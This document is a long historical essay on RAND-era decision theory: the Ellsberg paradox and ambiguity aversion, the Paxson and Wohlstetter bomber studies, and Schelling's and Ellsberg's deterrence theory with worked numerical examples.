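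A person who dislikes unknown odds can reply that the two deals are equally good before the toss, because the coin removes the ambiguity, but that the ambiguity returns after the toss. In that case, someone holding the second deal would not pay to exchange it before the toss but would pay something afterwards, however the coin landed. Defenders of expected utility regard that as a serious defect in a plan.

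Ellsberg thought the axiom gives poor advice when people don't know the probabilities. He stressed that the choices were "deliberate and orderly", and that many reasonable people did not wish to conform to the axioms. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, describes this as an attack on the normative value of Savage's theory, one that Ellsberg first put to fellow decision theorists at Harvard and RAND in the late 1950s. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed students written arguments against the choices they had made and let them reconsider. Most did not change their minds. They may have been persisting in an error, but people usually correct a slip in arithmetic when someone points it out.

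In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built ambiguity into the mathematics, with axioms for a person who considers a whole set of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility. For the urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. In the worst case, bet A is worth one third and B zero, while C is worth one third and D two thirds. The rule resembles a minimax strategy in which the unknown mixture of balls takes the place of the opponent.

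It is less clear how strongly people dislike ambiguity. The standard choice between A and B can't measure this. Anyone who thinks black and yellow equally likely will find the two bets equally good, so even a slight dislike of unknown odds will decide the choice. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the probability of red at which people became indifferent between the known and unknown bets. They found that treating the unknown colors as equally likely predicted people's choices better than the rival rules they tested, and that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect.

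### Advice and forecasts

Decision theory can be used to prescribe how people should choose or to predict how they will. Savage could accept that many people choose A and D and still advise them not to. An economist who uses the same theory to forecast behavior can't dismiss those choices, even if they are mistakes. The French economist Maurice Allais found similar violations in 1953 using gambles with known odds. Roth notes that Allais believed experiments could also help define what rational behavior is.

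In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee tested expected utility by offering people gambles for real money. They worked out each person's utility curve from the gambles they accepted, then used it to predict their choices among more complicated gambles. The predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", they wrote, though generally in the right direction. Davidson and Marschak, a philosopher and an economist, pointed to a more basic difficulty. The theories of von Neumann and Savage assume stable preferences, but people often choose differently when they face the same options again. Flood started from observed behavior instead. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, he studied players who improve their strategy as they go, using a model that Mosteller and Robert Bush had built to explain how rats learn.

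Advice and forecasts are harder to separate in a game. To advise one player, a theorist may first have to forecast what the other will do. A theorist who uses an equilibrium as the forecast assumes that the other player also follows the theory, so the advice can be bad even for a perfectly rational player if the opponent isn't rational.

Suppose a game theorist had told Williams that Alchian would defect in every round. Williams's best reply would have been to defect every time too. Alchian, who began by expecting Williams to do that, would probably have done the same. Williams would then have earned 50 cents instead of the 65 he actually earned, and Alchian would have earned nothing. The forecast would also have looked correct, because neither player would have tried the moves that could show it was wrong.

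A planner can also misread an opponent's beliefs, as the urn experiment shows. An analyst who sees someone choose A over B, and assumes they follow Savage's axioms, will conclude that they think black is less likely than red. The analyst will then expect them to choose C over D, and will often be wrong. Anyone who infers probabilities from choices runs this risk, including researchers who test a language model's preferences and analysts who study threats and surprise attack, as Ellsberg also did at RAND. In a crisis, the analyst may have only one or two past choices to go on, and no equivalent of the second pair of bets to reveal the mistake.

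## Two bomber studies: one rejected, one acted on

Systems analysis was the core of RAND's work, according to Hounshell, and few people there worked on experiments with pennies or urns. The mathematician Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, a study of strategic bombing that the Air Force rejected in 1950. Four years later RAND published a study of where to base the bombers, which changed policy, though not quite as the analysts had advised. Both teams compared ways of bombing the Soviet Union by their cost and effect, so the method alone can't explain why the Air Force could use only one of the results.

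### Paxson's cheap bombers

Paxson's group calculated the results of more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. They assumed the whole campaign would be a single strike and looked for the most damage at the least cost in dollars. They finished soon after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than anyone in the American military had predicted.

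The winner was a huge fleet of inexpensive, mass-produced bombers, much like those of the Second World War, that would carry atomic bombs to Soviet targets. An advanced bomber costs more partly because speed and altitude help it survive. In a one-strike war, a bomber that comes home has no further use, so under this criterion the money spent on getting it home is wasted. A large, cheap fleet can lose most of its planes and still deliver more bombs per dollar than an advanced one.

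It can do so only if there are enough bombs. Hounshell describes the American stock of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in an atomic bomb, as "breathtakingly low" then. Paxson's group left this out of its analysis.

Air Force officers hated the study. Almost all of them were pilots, and they had hoped RAND would recommend a bomber that far outperformed existing aircraft. Their disappointment didn't show that Paxson was wrong, since less impressive aircraft might have been the right ones to buy. But the pilots also had stronger grounds for objecting.

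### When damage per dollar picks the wrong force

Suppose the Air Force has $400 million to spend on one of two types of bomber. Each plane carries one atomic bomb, and one bomb destroys one target. The enemy shoots down every plane that fails to reach its target, and the others come home.

| | Cheap bomber | Advanced bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each plane | $1 million | $4 million |
| Chance of reaching the target | 30% | 80% |
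| Targets destroyed per $1 million, one strike | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Targets destroyed by the whole fleet, one strike | 120 | 80 |
| Targets destroyed by the whole fleet, three strikes | about 167 | about 195 |
| Targets destroyed in one strike with only 100 bombs | 30 | 80 |

The cheap bomber clearly does more damage per dollar. If the Air Force buys 400 of them and sends them all once, they destroy 120 targets, compared with 80 for the 100 advanced bombers the same money buys.

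If the war lasts for three strikes, the ranking changes. Only 120 of the cheap bombers return from the first strike and 36 from the second, so the cheap fleet destroys 167 targets in total (120 + 36 + 11). The advanced fleet destroys 195 (80 + 64 + 51).

A shortage of bombs changes the ranking even in a single strike. With 100 bombs, only 100 of the cheap planes can be armed, and they destroy 30 targets. If the war plan requires 60, 75 advanced bombers should be enough, at a cost of $300 million, but the cheap bomber can't meet the requirement at any price. The 300 unarmed planes might help the armed ones get through by flying as decoys, but a ratio calculated for one plane at a time leaves out both that effect and the bomb shortage.

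Damage per dollar is a misleading measure because it leaves out every scarce resource except money and doesn't specify how much damage is enough. One cheap bomber has the same ratio as 400. An analyst can avoid both mistakes by holding either the task or the budget fixed and then adding the other limits, such as the number of bombs. These limits can change during a study. According to American Heritage, faster production was already easing the shortage of fissile material before the hydrogen bomb arrived. A planner looking far enough ahead might therefore have been justified in assuming plenty of bombs, but would have had to state and defend that forecast.

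### The specification problem

After Paxson's failure, RAND's researchers carried out a major review of systems analysis and wrote a great deal about the specification problem. As Hounshell describes it, they had to ask what an analysis should optimize, what it was actually optimizing, and how anyone could be sure that optimization was possible in something as large, changeable and uncertain as a global nuclear war.

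More arithmetic would not have helped with any of these in the bomber example. Someone had to decide how many strikes to plan for and how many targets were enough. Paxson's group had searched an enormous number of options, but a search only finds the best option by the criterion it uses. If the criterion is wrong, a wider search may find a force whose score depends even more on the error.

RAND tried again with the Air Defense Study, begun in late 1950 and completed in 1951. Its cost figures came mostly from 1949 and 1950 data, and RAND later had to warn readers that aircraft and missiles had since become more expensive for reasons beyond general inflation. The larger problem, in Hounshell's account, was that the project again failed to produce a workable method for planning air warfare as a whole. An internal document concluded that RAND should concentrate on "key component problems in which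 large payoffs may exist" and attempt no further broad systems analysis in the field.

RAND stopped pursuing a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower questions, such as whether missiles or bombers should deliver nuclear weapons. Its analysts also began to write down rules based on their experience, as Kahn and Mann did in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957). The most famous of the narrower studies was about air bases.

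### Four ways to base a bomber

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), known at RAND as R-266, took most of the Air Force's plans for 1956 to 1961 as given and did not try to design a new bomber. Under those plans, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which was responsible for long-range nuclear attack, would have a force consisting mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions. In peacetime most of the B-47s would sit on some 30 bases in the United States. When war broke out, nearly all of them would move to overseas bases and fight from there.

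Albert Wohlstetter led the study. He and his colleagues looked at four distances from each possible base: to the targets, to good entry points through Soviet defenses, to supplies in the United States, and to the places the enemy could attack it from. Moving a base closer to the targets shortened the bombers' flights but also shortened the enemy's. The team compared four systems, all of which kept the bombers mainly in the United States in peacetime.

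| System | How the B-47s would fight |
|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | From bases close to the Soviet Union |
| Intermediate overseas bases | From overseas bases further back |
| Air refueling | From the United States, taking fuel from tanker aircraft |
| Ground refueling | From the United States, landing briefly overseas for fuel |

A B-47 could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling. From the most forward home bases, the Soviet industrial heartland was between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles away. Tankers could extend that range, but a bomber with its share of tankers cost three times as much as an unrefueled B-47 for targets 3,600 nautical miles away, five times as much at 4,200 miles, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles.

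Ground refueling was far cheaper. Buying, equipping and supporting a refueling base added only about 15 percent to the cost of buying a wing of B-47s and operating it in the United States for three years, not counting the costs of defending the base and repairing damage. Wohlstetter (1958) explained the difference in a later lecture, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*. Fuel is the cheapest and bulkiest part of a bombing system. Air refueling requires aircraft to haul it long distances during a war, while slow freighters can carry it to overseas bases in peacetime.

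The team then costed a summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, first with ground refueling and then with air refueling, using the same bombers and home bases. The campaign cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling, and the cost of extending the bombers' range alone was about six times as high. Even these figures depended on sending fewer air-refueled bombers at a time to save on tankers. The smaller waves lost more aircraft to Soviet fighters, and the extra losses came to about 30 percent of the value of the bombers in the ground-refueled force.

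### Letting the enemy reply

In those calculations the Soviet Union had spread its fighters evenly, but it could move them. The shortest routes from the United States approach from the north, and if the bombers always came that way, Soviet commanders could concentrate their day fighters there and shoot down more bombers. Refueling bases around the edge of the Soviet Union would force them to spread their fighters out. The bases would also let the bombers enter from the south, where they could make more use of darkness, which would help because the team expected the Soviet Union to have few effective night fighters in 1956.

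The Soviet Union could also bomb the bases. The team estimated that a single surprise strike might destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on their home bases, given the warning and defenses planned for 1956. The estimate assumed that the Soviet Union would commit 120 atomic bombs to attacking SAC, an average of four for each of the 30 bases. With adequate warning, losses would fall below 20 percent, because crews could fly most of the planes away. But 18 of the home bases were so close to the coasts or the Canadian border that they would have less than two hours' warning, and some less than one.

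Overseas bases were worse. About five sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, and most would have too little warning to evacuate. Moving them somewhat further back did not help much. It would reduce the number of attacks an enemy could make with ordinary explosives, but a single atomic bomb could wreck the aircraft on a base. The intermediate bases were still outside the American radar network, and their bombers had further to fly.

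Wohlstetter's team evaluated overseas operation in a stronger form than the Air Force had planned, with more radar, more interceptors, shelters and better-spaced aircraft at the advanced bases. In one comparison, these measures raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 percent but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35 percent, which implies that the share of bombers surviving doubled (1.30 / 0.65 = 2).

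The improvement depended on how many bombs the enemy used. Against 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each and 200 Soviet bombers, the improved advanced bases did better than air refueling but worse than ground refueling. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, the improved bases were about as expensive as air refueling. The intermediate bases came last overall because they had both long flights and high losses on the ground.

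The refueling system was much less sensitive to the number of enemy bombs. A bomber would need to spend only two or three hours on a base near Soviet territory, so an attacker would usually find the runway empty. The team suggested using more bases than the traffic required, with dummy aircraft, feints and irregular visits, and mentioned "random strategy" as a way to make the bombers harder to find. This was a practical use of the idea behind the airfield game's minimax strategies, and nobody needed to work out exact probabilities.

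Wohlstetter called matching each American choice with the enemy's best reply "one kind of minimax analysis". He thought an analyst could sometimes learn more from such matching than from a formal game. He argued that players in a game put their ingenuity into exploiting the rules, but too often "the real questions in doubt concern the rules of the game".

### Safe bombers in the Antarctic

In his lecture, Wohlstetter also explains how the team handled the specification problem. They first used narrow criteria, such as the number of bombers that survived an attack on their bases, to eliminate poor options. This was safe only if a broader criterion would not reverse the result.

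He illustrated the danger with a deliberately silly plan in which the Air Force would take its bombers apart and bury each one under concrete in the Antarctic. The bombers would be safe from Soviet attack, "But so also would the enemy." Some serious plans for long-range operation had a milder form of the same fault, because they required so much spending on tankers that they gave up more bombers than they saved on the ground.

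The final comparison therefore used a broader criterion, the cost of destroying a given set of targets after allowing for Soviet air defenses and Soviet attacks on the bases. The team also compared how many targets each system could destroy for the same budget. Ground refueling did better on both measures, and by a wider margin when the budget was fixed. The cost criterion was much better than Paxson's damage per dollar because it set the size of the task and took into account what the enemy might do.

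RAND had narrowed the decision after the Air Defense Study, but Wohlstetter's team, if anything, broadened the criterion that base planners had been using. The Air Force had told contractors to group buildings closely to save on roads and plumbing, which made sense as long as nobody was likely to bomb the base. On home bases this had put buildings near the point where a bomb would do most damage to the parked aircraft. An analyst who accepted these instructions could have designed a cheaper base that made the bomber force easier to destroy.

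### Results that could survive a wrong assumption

Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, so they varied the number and size of the bombs, the number of aircraft carrying them and the location of Soviet fighters. They also examined what would happen if each system was planned for one level of attack and then met a heavier one. Systems that relied on having just the right number of reserve bombers suffered more, because planners could no longer count on having bought that number.

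Where possible, the team made assumptions that favored the options they went on to reject. For example, they made no allowance for bombers lost during repeated air refueling, and air refueling still cost more than three times as much. Wohlstetter called this an *a fortiori* argument: if an option loses under favorable assumptions, a more realistic estimate will only make it lose by more.

This required less precise beliefs from the analysts than expected utility does. In his lecture, Wohlstetter criticized criteria that required an exact probability for events such as the loss of Britain as an ally, because "none of us knows how to do this". He wanted to find or design systems for which rough judgments would be enough. A planner might reasonably say that losing a few overseas bases was more likely than losing all of them, without being able to estimate the probability of either.

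Redesigning the options could also make the analysis easier. A bombed runway is useful only if aircraft can still reach an undamaged stretch of it, and calculating every possible route across a damaged base would have taken a lot of computer time. Extra taxiways were cheap, and with enough of them, aircraft would almost certainly still have a route to any usable stretch of runway, so the analysts no longer had to model the routes.

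The study still had limits, since most of its campaigns used one set of industrial targets. The team conceded that overseas operating bases had advantages for attacking an advancing army, where targets change quickly, and would also look better if the Soviet threat were much smaller. But refueling bases could later become operating bases, so choosing them committed the Air Force less firmly than the original plan did.

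### Advice for a decision the Air Force had to make

The Air Force was already negotiating for and building overseas bases, so it had to make the decision with or without RAND. Most of the sites it had chosen would also work for the recommended system. Officers could keep their B-47s and many of their bases while changing how they used them. Paxson, by contrast, had told pilots to buy a different kind of air force. The base study probably benefited from not trying to change the choice of aircraft.

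Some recommendations were small enough for SAC to adopt without waiting for a new base system. The team proposed a continuous statistical assessment of unidentified aircraft on radar, which would automatically trigger an evacuation when it passed a set level. SAC could set the level low enough to cause a real evacuation two or three times a year, as practice. The team also suggested keeping at least a few crew members at vulnerable bases at all times. They noted that a base might stand idle for weeks or months after an attack for lack of spare bomb-bay doors and control surfaces, which were cheap to stock but seldom needed replacing in peacetime.

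*Winning the Battle of the Airfields* (Vick and Ashby, 2021), RAND's history of its research on air bases, traces the project to a preliminary paper Wohlstetter wrote in 1951. In 1953 RAND gave the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for development a 32-page top-secret summary. The full report, about 430 pages long, followed in 1954. Officers on the Air Staff and at SAC helped with the project, and a separate RAND team independently confirmed the findings about the vulnerability of home bases.

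RAND also took up objections that mattered to the Air Force, even when its own models had left them out. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, an analyst quoted testimony by General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, that a bomber refueling two or three times in the air would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. RAND's formal comparisons had mostly left out the exact timing of a campaign, but the 1954 report addressed it. The team found that even if bombers on overseas bases flew twice as often as ground-refueled bombers from home, the ground-refueled force would destroy targets faster for the same budget, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defenses and bombers that never left the ground. Twice as often is a much smaller gap than Vandenberg's figures suggest, but his figures were for air refueling, and a stop on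 the ground need not take as long.

### The Air Force buys tankers

Vick and Ashby write that the study convinced Air Force leaders and other decision-makers that the vulnerability of overseas bases was an urgent problem. For the long term, however, the Air Force chose air refueling, the option RAND had judged too expensive.

Vick and Ashby give three reasons. Air Force leaders believed, correctly, that the government would pay for tankers because nuclear forces were such a high priority. Soviet hydrogen bombs would make the forward refueling bases more vulnerable than RAND had assumed. And General Curtis LeMay, the head of SAC, wanted more long-range B-52 bombers and wanted to stop relying on overseas bases.

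The first reason concerns a central assumption of RAND's calculation, which compared what each system could do with a fixed budget. If the Air Force could get a larger budget for tankers, it could buy them without giving up bombers. The cost difference would still matter to taxpayers, but the Air Force would have less reason to care about it. RAND's work remained useful to the officers who rejected its preferred option, since it contained detailed data on how an air-refueled force would operate.

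The Air Force also departed from the study on how to protect bombers based in the United States. Wohlstetter's team had ranked evacuating the bombers well above operating them in small, scattered units, which they thought would usually cost more than it saved. By 1956 the secretary of the Air Force was telling the Senate about a program to disperse SAC's U.S. bases and about continued work on keeping bombers on alert.

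### How much did RAND change?

Hounshell calls the base study perhaps RAND's most famous systems analysis, and the one with the greatest effect on Air Force policy up to 1962. But he thinks its fame has distorted accounts of RAND's history by leading people to judge the whole organization from one part of its work.

The 1954 report contains evidence against giving RAND all the credit. Heavy bombers were already due to fly from the United States and stop at overseas bases. By the time the report appeared, the Air Force also planned to operate some of its medium bombers similarly. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the recent changes in planning to the growing Soviet stock of nuclear weapons. RAND had presented its findings before the report appeared, so its work may have contributed, but we can't tell from the dates how much of this the Air Force would have done anyway. Vick and Ashby,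 who credit the study with a large effect, were RAND researchers writing about RAND's achievements.

The timing of the danger is also disputable. Vick and Ashby say the Soviet Union was still years away from having enough nuclear weapons and long-range aircraft to carry out such an attack. The Soviet TU-4 bomber could not reach the American bases and return without refueling, and the RAND team assumed that crews might refuel or fly one-way missions. The estimate of 75 to 85 percent losses describes what could happen if the Soviet Union committed 120 bombs and delivered many of them. It does not show that Soviet leaders had that force or intended to use it that way.

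A defender of the study can reply that the United States also needed years to build radar stations and fighter defenses, so waiting for proof of the threat would have been dangerous. This is a good argument for precautions such as better warning and evacuation, which the team thought would cost little compared with the damage they could prevent. It is a weaker argument for an expensive fleet of tankers, because the right time to buy them depended on how quickly Soviet forces would grow. Ground refueling came out best against both 30 bombs and 120, so RAND's ranking did not depend on the higher figure, although the sense of emergency depended on it much more.

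Wohlstetter later argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that vulnerable forces could make war more likely, a point the 1954 report had not developed. By then missiles were changing the problem. RAND had already warned in another 1954 document that a modest number of Soviet intercontinental missiles could destroy most of SAC even if the Air Force adopted every defense RAND had recommended. Radar near the targets might give two and a half to three minutes' warning, far too little for crews to evacuate the bombers.

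## Deterrence: from bargaining theory to nuclear doctrine

Once missiles could arrive within minutes, each superpower had a reason to fire early even if neither wanted a war. A minimax strategy was little help, because both sides would lose a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote for RAND in 1958 and spent the next year there, wanted a theory for enemies who share an interest in avoiding disaster. Ellsberg and Wohlstetter worked on the same problem. Much of the vocabulary of American nuclear policy came from their ideas, though it is harder to show how much they changed the policy itself.

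### Conflict as bargaining

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as a kind of bargaining. A union on strike wants more money from the employer but gains nothing by bankrupting the firm. Two hostile governments likewise compete for territory and influence, but both prefer almost any settlement to mutual destruction. John Strachey, a former British war minister who was writing a book on disarmament, told Schelling that he had never understood this before and had assumed that people could deal with the shared and opposed interests separately.

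Giving up an option can help a player in bargaining, though it never can in a zero-sum game. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, and the seller knows this. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer if he simply calls $16,000 his final offer. So the buyer makes a public, binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is above his limit, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling called this tactic commitment. It can fail if the seller has already made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, or if the seller pays the third person to cancel the buyer's bet.

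People who can't communicate may still settle on a focal point, an outcome that each expects the other to expect. Schelling asked 40 people to claim a share of $100 without talking to their partners. Each pair would receive what they claimed only if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Claims of $60 and $40 are as much an equilibrium as an even split, but 36 of the 40 claimed $50. Schelling thought enemies might limit a war in the same way, for example by stopping at the obvious line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

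He admitted that his sample was unscientific. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in *Dissent* magazine, Green objected that the subjects shared a culture and had no quarrel with one another. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had induced something like real hostility in similar experiments, and his tentative conclusions suggested the opposite.

Schelling's most influential idea dealt with threats that nobody would want to carry out. A government can't easily convince an enemy that it would start an all-out war over a minor provocation, but it can do something that makes such a war more likely. If someone in a small boat threatens to drown everyone aboard, the others may not believe him, but they will take notice if he starts rocking it. Schelling thought a limited war in Europe would create this kind of risk, because panic or a false alarm might turn it into a general war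 even if both governments wanted to contain it.

Both sides can see the danger here, unlike in a minimax strategy, where a player randomizes to hide a move. The threat works because neither side fully controls the danger. If the enemy ignores a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, both sides will probably still survive. But the risk accumulates, so a crisis with a 1 percent chance of general war each week would have about a 41 percent chance of causing one within a year.

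### Two frightened players

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper that became a chapter of the book, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. It seems that a small initial fear could grow with every round of "he thinks I think".

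To test this, Schelling set up a game with the following payoffs to each side.

| | Other side waits | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | ½ | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | −½ |

In Schelling's model, peace is the best outcome for both sides, but each has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent, a planned attack is worth 0.8 × ½, or 0.40, while waiting is worth 0.64 after allowing for mistaken attacks by either side, so both wait. If the chance is 80 percent, attacking is worth 0.10 and waiting only 0.04, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice when the chance rises above 50 percent.

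In this game, fear left both sides' plans unchanged below 50 percent and made war certain above it. Schelling found the gradual growth in fear he was looking for only when he added imperfect warning systems. A government can set its system to react to weaker signals, which means it misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers. That makes the government more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its enemy a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

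Suppose that when one side's chance of attacking by mistake rises, the other's rises by half as much. If something adds 3 percentage points to one side's chance, the two sides' reactions to each other will bring that increase to 4 points and raise the other side's chance by 2. If each side's chance rose by more than the other's had, mutual fear would keep pushing both chances up.

Both sides would be safer if they made their systems less sensitive, but neither can observe how the other will interpret a radar signal. Schelling therefore looked for changes an enemy could see. A government might choose forces that are bad at surprise attack, or even help pay for its enemy's warning equipment. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business.

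### The critical risk

How sure must a government be of an attack before it does better to strike first? Let *a* be the value it places on continued peace, *s* the value of striking first and *d* the value of being struck. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*a* + *qd*. Striking is worth *s*. It does better to strike when

*q* > (*a* − *s*) / (*a* − *d*)

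The numerator is the cost of attacking needlessly, and the denominator is that cost plus the cost of waiting when an attack is coming, *s* − *d*. Ellsberg (1960) derived this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* and called it the "critical risk". He credited Wohlstetter with many of the ideas he formalized, and Schelling with the analysis of how each side's fear affects the other's. The numbers below are invented to show how the threshold moves.

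| Situation | *a* | *s* | *d* | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
| The government protects its own forces | 0 | −60 | −70 | 0.86 |
| Its enemy protects its forces | 0 | −90 | −100 | 0.90 |
| A crisis makes continued peace look worse | −50 | −60 | −100 | 0.20 |
| Its enemy adds exposed missiles nearby | 0 | −62 | −150 | 0.41 |

A government that expects its protected forces to survive an attack has less to fear from waiting, so *d* rises. Its enemy also has less to gain from a surprise attack, because more weapons will be left to strike back. Ellsberg emphasized this second effect and wanted the United States to raise the Soviet threshold with submarines and hardened missiles, which would survive an attack without making an American first strike much more effective. If both changes happened together, striking first would be worth −90 and being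 struck −70. The government would then do better to wait even if it was certain of being attacked.

The last row represents Ellsberg's main example, the slow, unprotected missiles that the United States was placing in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them first, so they barely reduced the value of a Soviet first strike, although many people thought that any additional weapon would help to deter an attack. The missiles would do great damage if the United States fired first, so they would make waiting more dangerous for Soviet leaders, who might also become more suspicious of American intentions.

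The calculation assumes a single decision-maker with consistent preferences and only two choices, to attack or to wait. It also treats a first strike as equally valuable whether or not the enemy was about to attack, and it takes *q* as given. Ellsberg's urn problem, which he published a year later, shows another difficulty, which is that a leader may have no clear idea of *q* and may dislike unknown odds. Suppose a leader gives three quarters of the weight to a best estimate of 0.50 and the rest to the worst case, a certain attack. The leader will act as if *q* were about 0.63, and will strike if the threshold is 0.60.

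Ellsberg called the method "at most" a "machine for asking useful questions", but he thought it was better than the cruder models that policymakers used without stating them.

### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that only weapons able to survive an attack could deter one. He had reached a similar view in the bomber-base study, and now applied it to the whole nuclear force. He was replying to the many Western commentators who thought nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible because any attacker would suffer terrible retaliation. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even a well-sheltered bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack such an enemy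 could direct at it.

A retaliatory force had to do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses and destroy its targets. A system that did one of these well could do another badly. Submarines, for example, were hard to find but also hard to communicate with. If each weapon had an 80 percent chance of completing each of the five wartime steps, only about a third would destroy their targets.

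Wohlstetter compared two vulnerable nuclear powers to gunfighters who can each hope to survive only by shooting first. If both sides protected their forces, they would feel much less pressure to strike first and could take more care over false alarms. He praised the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious warning but turned back unless they received a further order to attack. If bombers instead attacked unless they were recalled, a single radio failure could start a war.

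He also saw that deterrence could conflict with safety. Keeping more weapons ready and spreading them more widely would make a deliberate attack less attractive but accidents more likely.

Wohlstetter's general argument has held up better than his sense of urgency. He warned that at critical moments in the 1960s the United States might lack the power to deter an attack, but in September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had just four operational intercontinental missiles. Others had already used the essay to argue for more than protection. In February 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* cited Wohlstetter in support of a deterrent force that was "overwhelming — not marginal".

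### What reached policy

The clearest example of a protected force was Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater. The Navy first deployed it in 1960. Wohlstetter's essay already lists Polaris among the weapons under development, so the essay can't have been the reason for building it, though people sometimes see the missile as a product of deterrence theory.

In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014), the economist Alexander Field finds it hard to trace Schelling's influence on the nuclear debates of the 1950s. He notes that the war plan President Kennedy inherited left little room for bargaining. Its largest option called for 3,423 nuclear weapons in response to an actual or even impending conventional attack on Europe, and planners expected it to kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. The Air Force did come to support a more selective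 strategy of attacking military targets first, but Field attributes this to rivalry with the Navy. The Navy's Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to hit such targets, so the strategy protected the Air Force's budget.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, adopted a standard much closer to Wohlstetter's. It required that American forces still be able to destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing a Soviet first strike. McNamara could also use the standard to resist requests for more weapons. In 1962 he and Kennedy limited land-based intercontinental missiles to 1,054, when the Air Force wanted 3,000. But as Field points out, the operational war plan never changed to match the new emphasis, so the theory is easier to see in decisions about what to buy than in plans for fighting a war.

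Schelling had more visible influence on arms control. Traditional disarmers wanted fewer weapons, especially the most destructive ones. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) described a widespread change in thinking over the previous year or so, and attributed much of it to concern about surprise attack. A government could now cooperate with its enemy without weakening its own defense, and he hoped this might even win over the military services.

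The change led Schelling to the odd conclusion that a treaty with a high limit on missiles could be safer than one with a low limit, because a country that cheated would have to hide far more missiles to gain an advantage. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to leave only 100. If the country has 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. This depends on each missile carrying a single warhead. Once one missile could carry several, an attacker could destroy more missiles than it used.

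Schelling also influenced policy through people he knew. He recommended his friend John McNaughton for an arms control post in the Pentagon and promised to teach him the subject. McNaughton then helped to persuade the Pentagon not to block the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. (He later drew on Schelling's ideas when planning the bombing of North Vietnam.)

The direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, also from 1963, is harder to credit to anyone's theory. Schelling and several others had suggested something like it, but the two governments set it up only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled.

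When Schelling won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2005, the committee credited him with developing game theory further and applying it to major social questions. In a preface to the 1980 edition of his book, however, he had written that he was mistaken to hope that game theory would turn toward practical problems. The editor of one policy journal had made him remove a few two-by-two tables because they might intimidate readers.

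### Whose payoffs, and whose fears?

Green thought formal deterrence theory made personal opinions look like science. To compare strategies, a theorist must put numbers on what people value, and Green saw no reason to think anyone could do this for national survival. He noticed that the theorists' examples always favored policies they already supported. This criticism is partly fair. Ellsberg's example went against an existing American program, but Wohlstetter had opposed the same missiles two years earlier without using algebra.

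Green also doubted that governments could be rational in the required way. Officials work under pressure with poor information, and a series of steps that each look sensible may end in disaster. Schelling had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished, and he built this unpredictability into his account of threats that leave something to chance. But most of his formal models treat each country as one player.

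The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to assume others can see their peaceful intentions, and to interpret an opponent's actions as more coordinated than they are. This matters for the critical risk because a government acts on its own estimate of *q*. If it mistakes an enemy's defensive precautions for preparations to attack, its estimate may pass the threshold when the real danger is small. Protecting its forces raises the threshold but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

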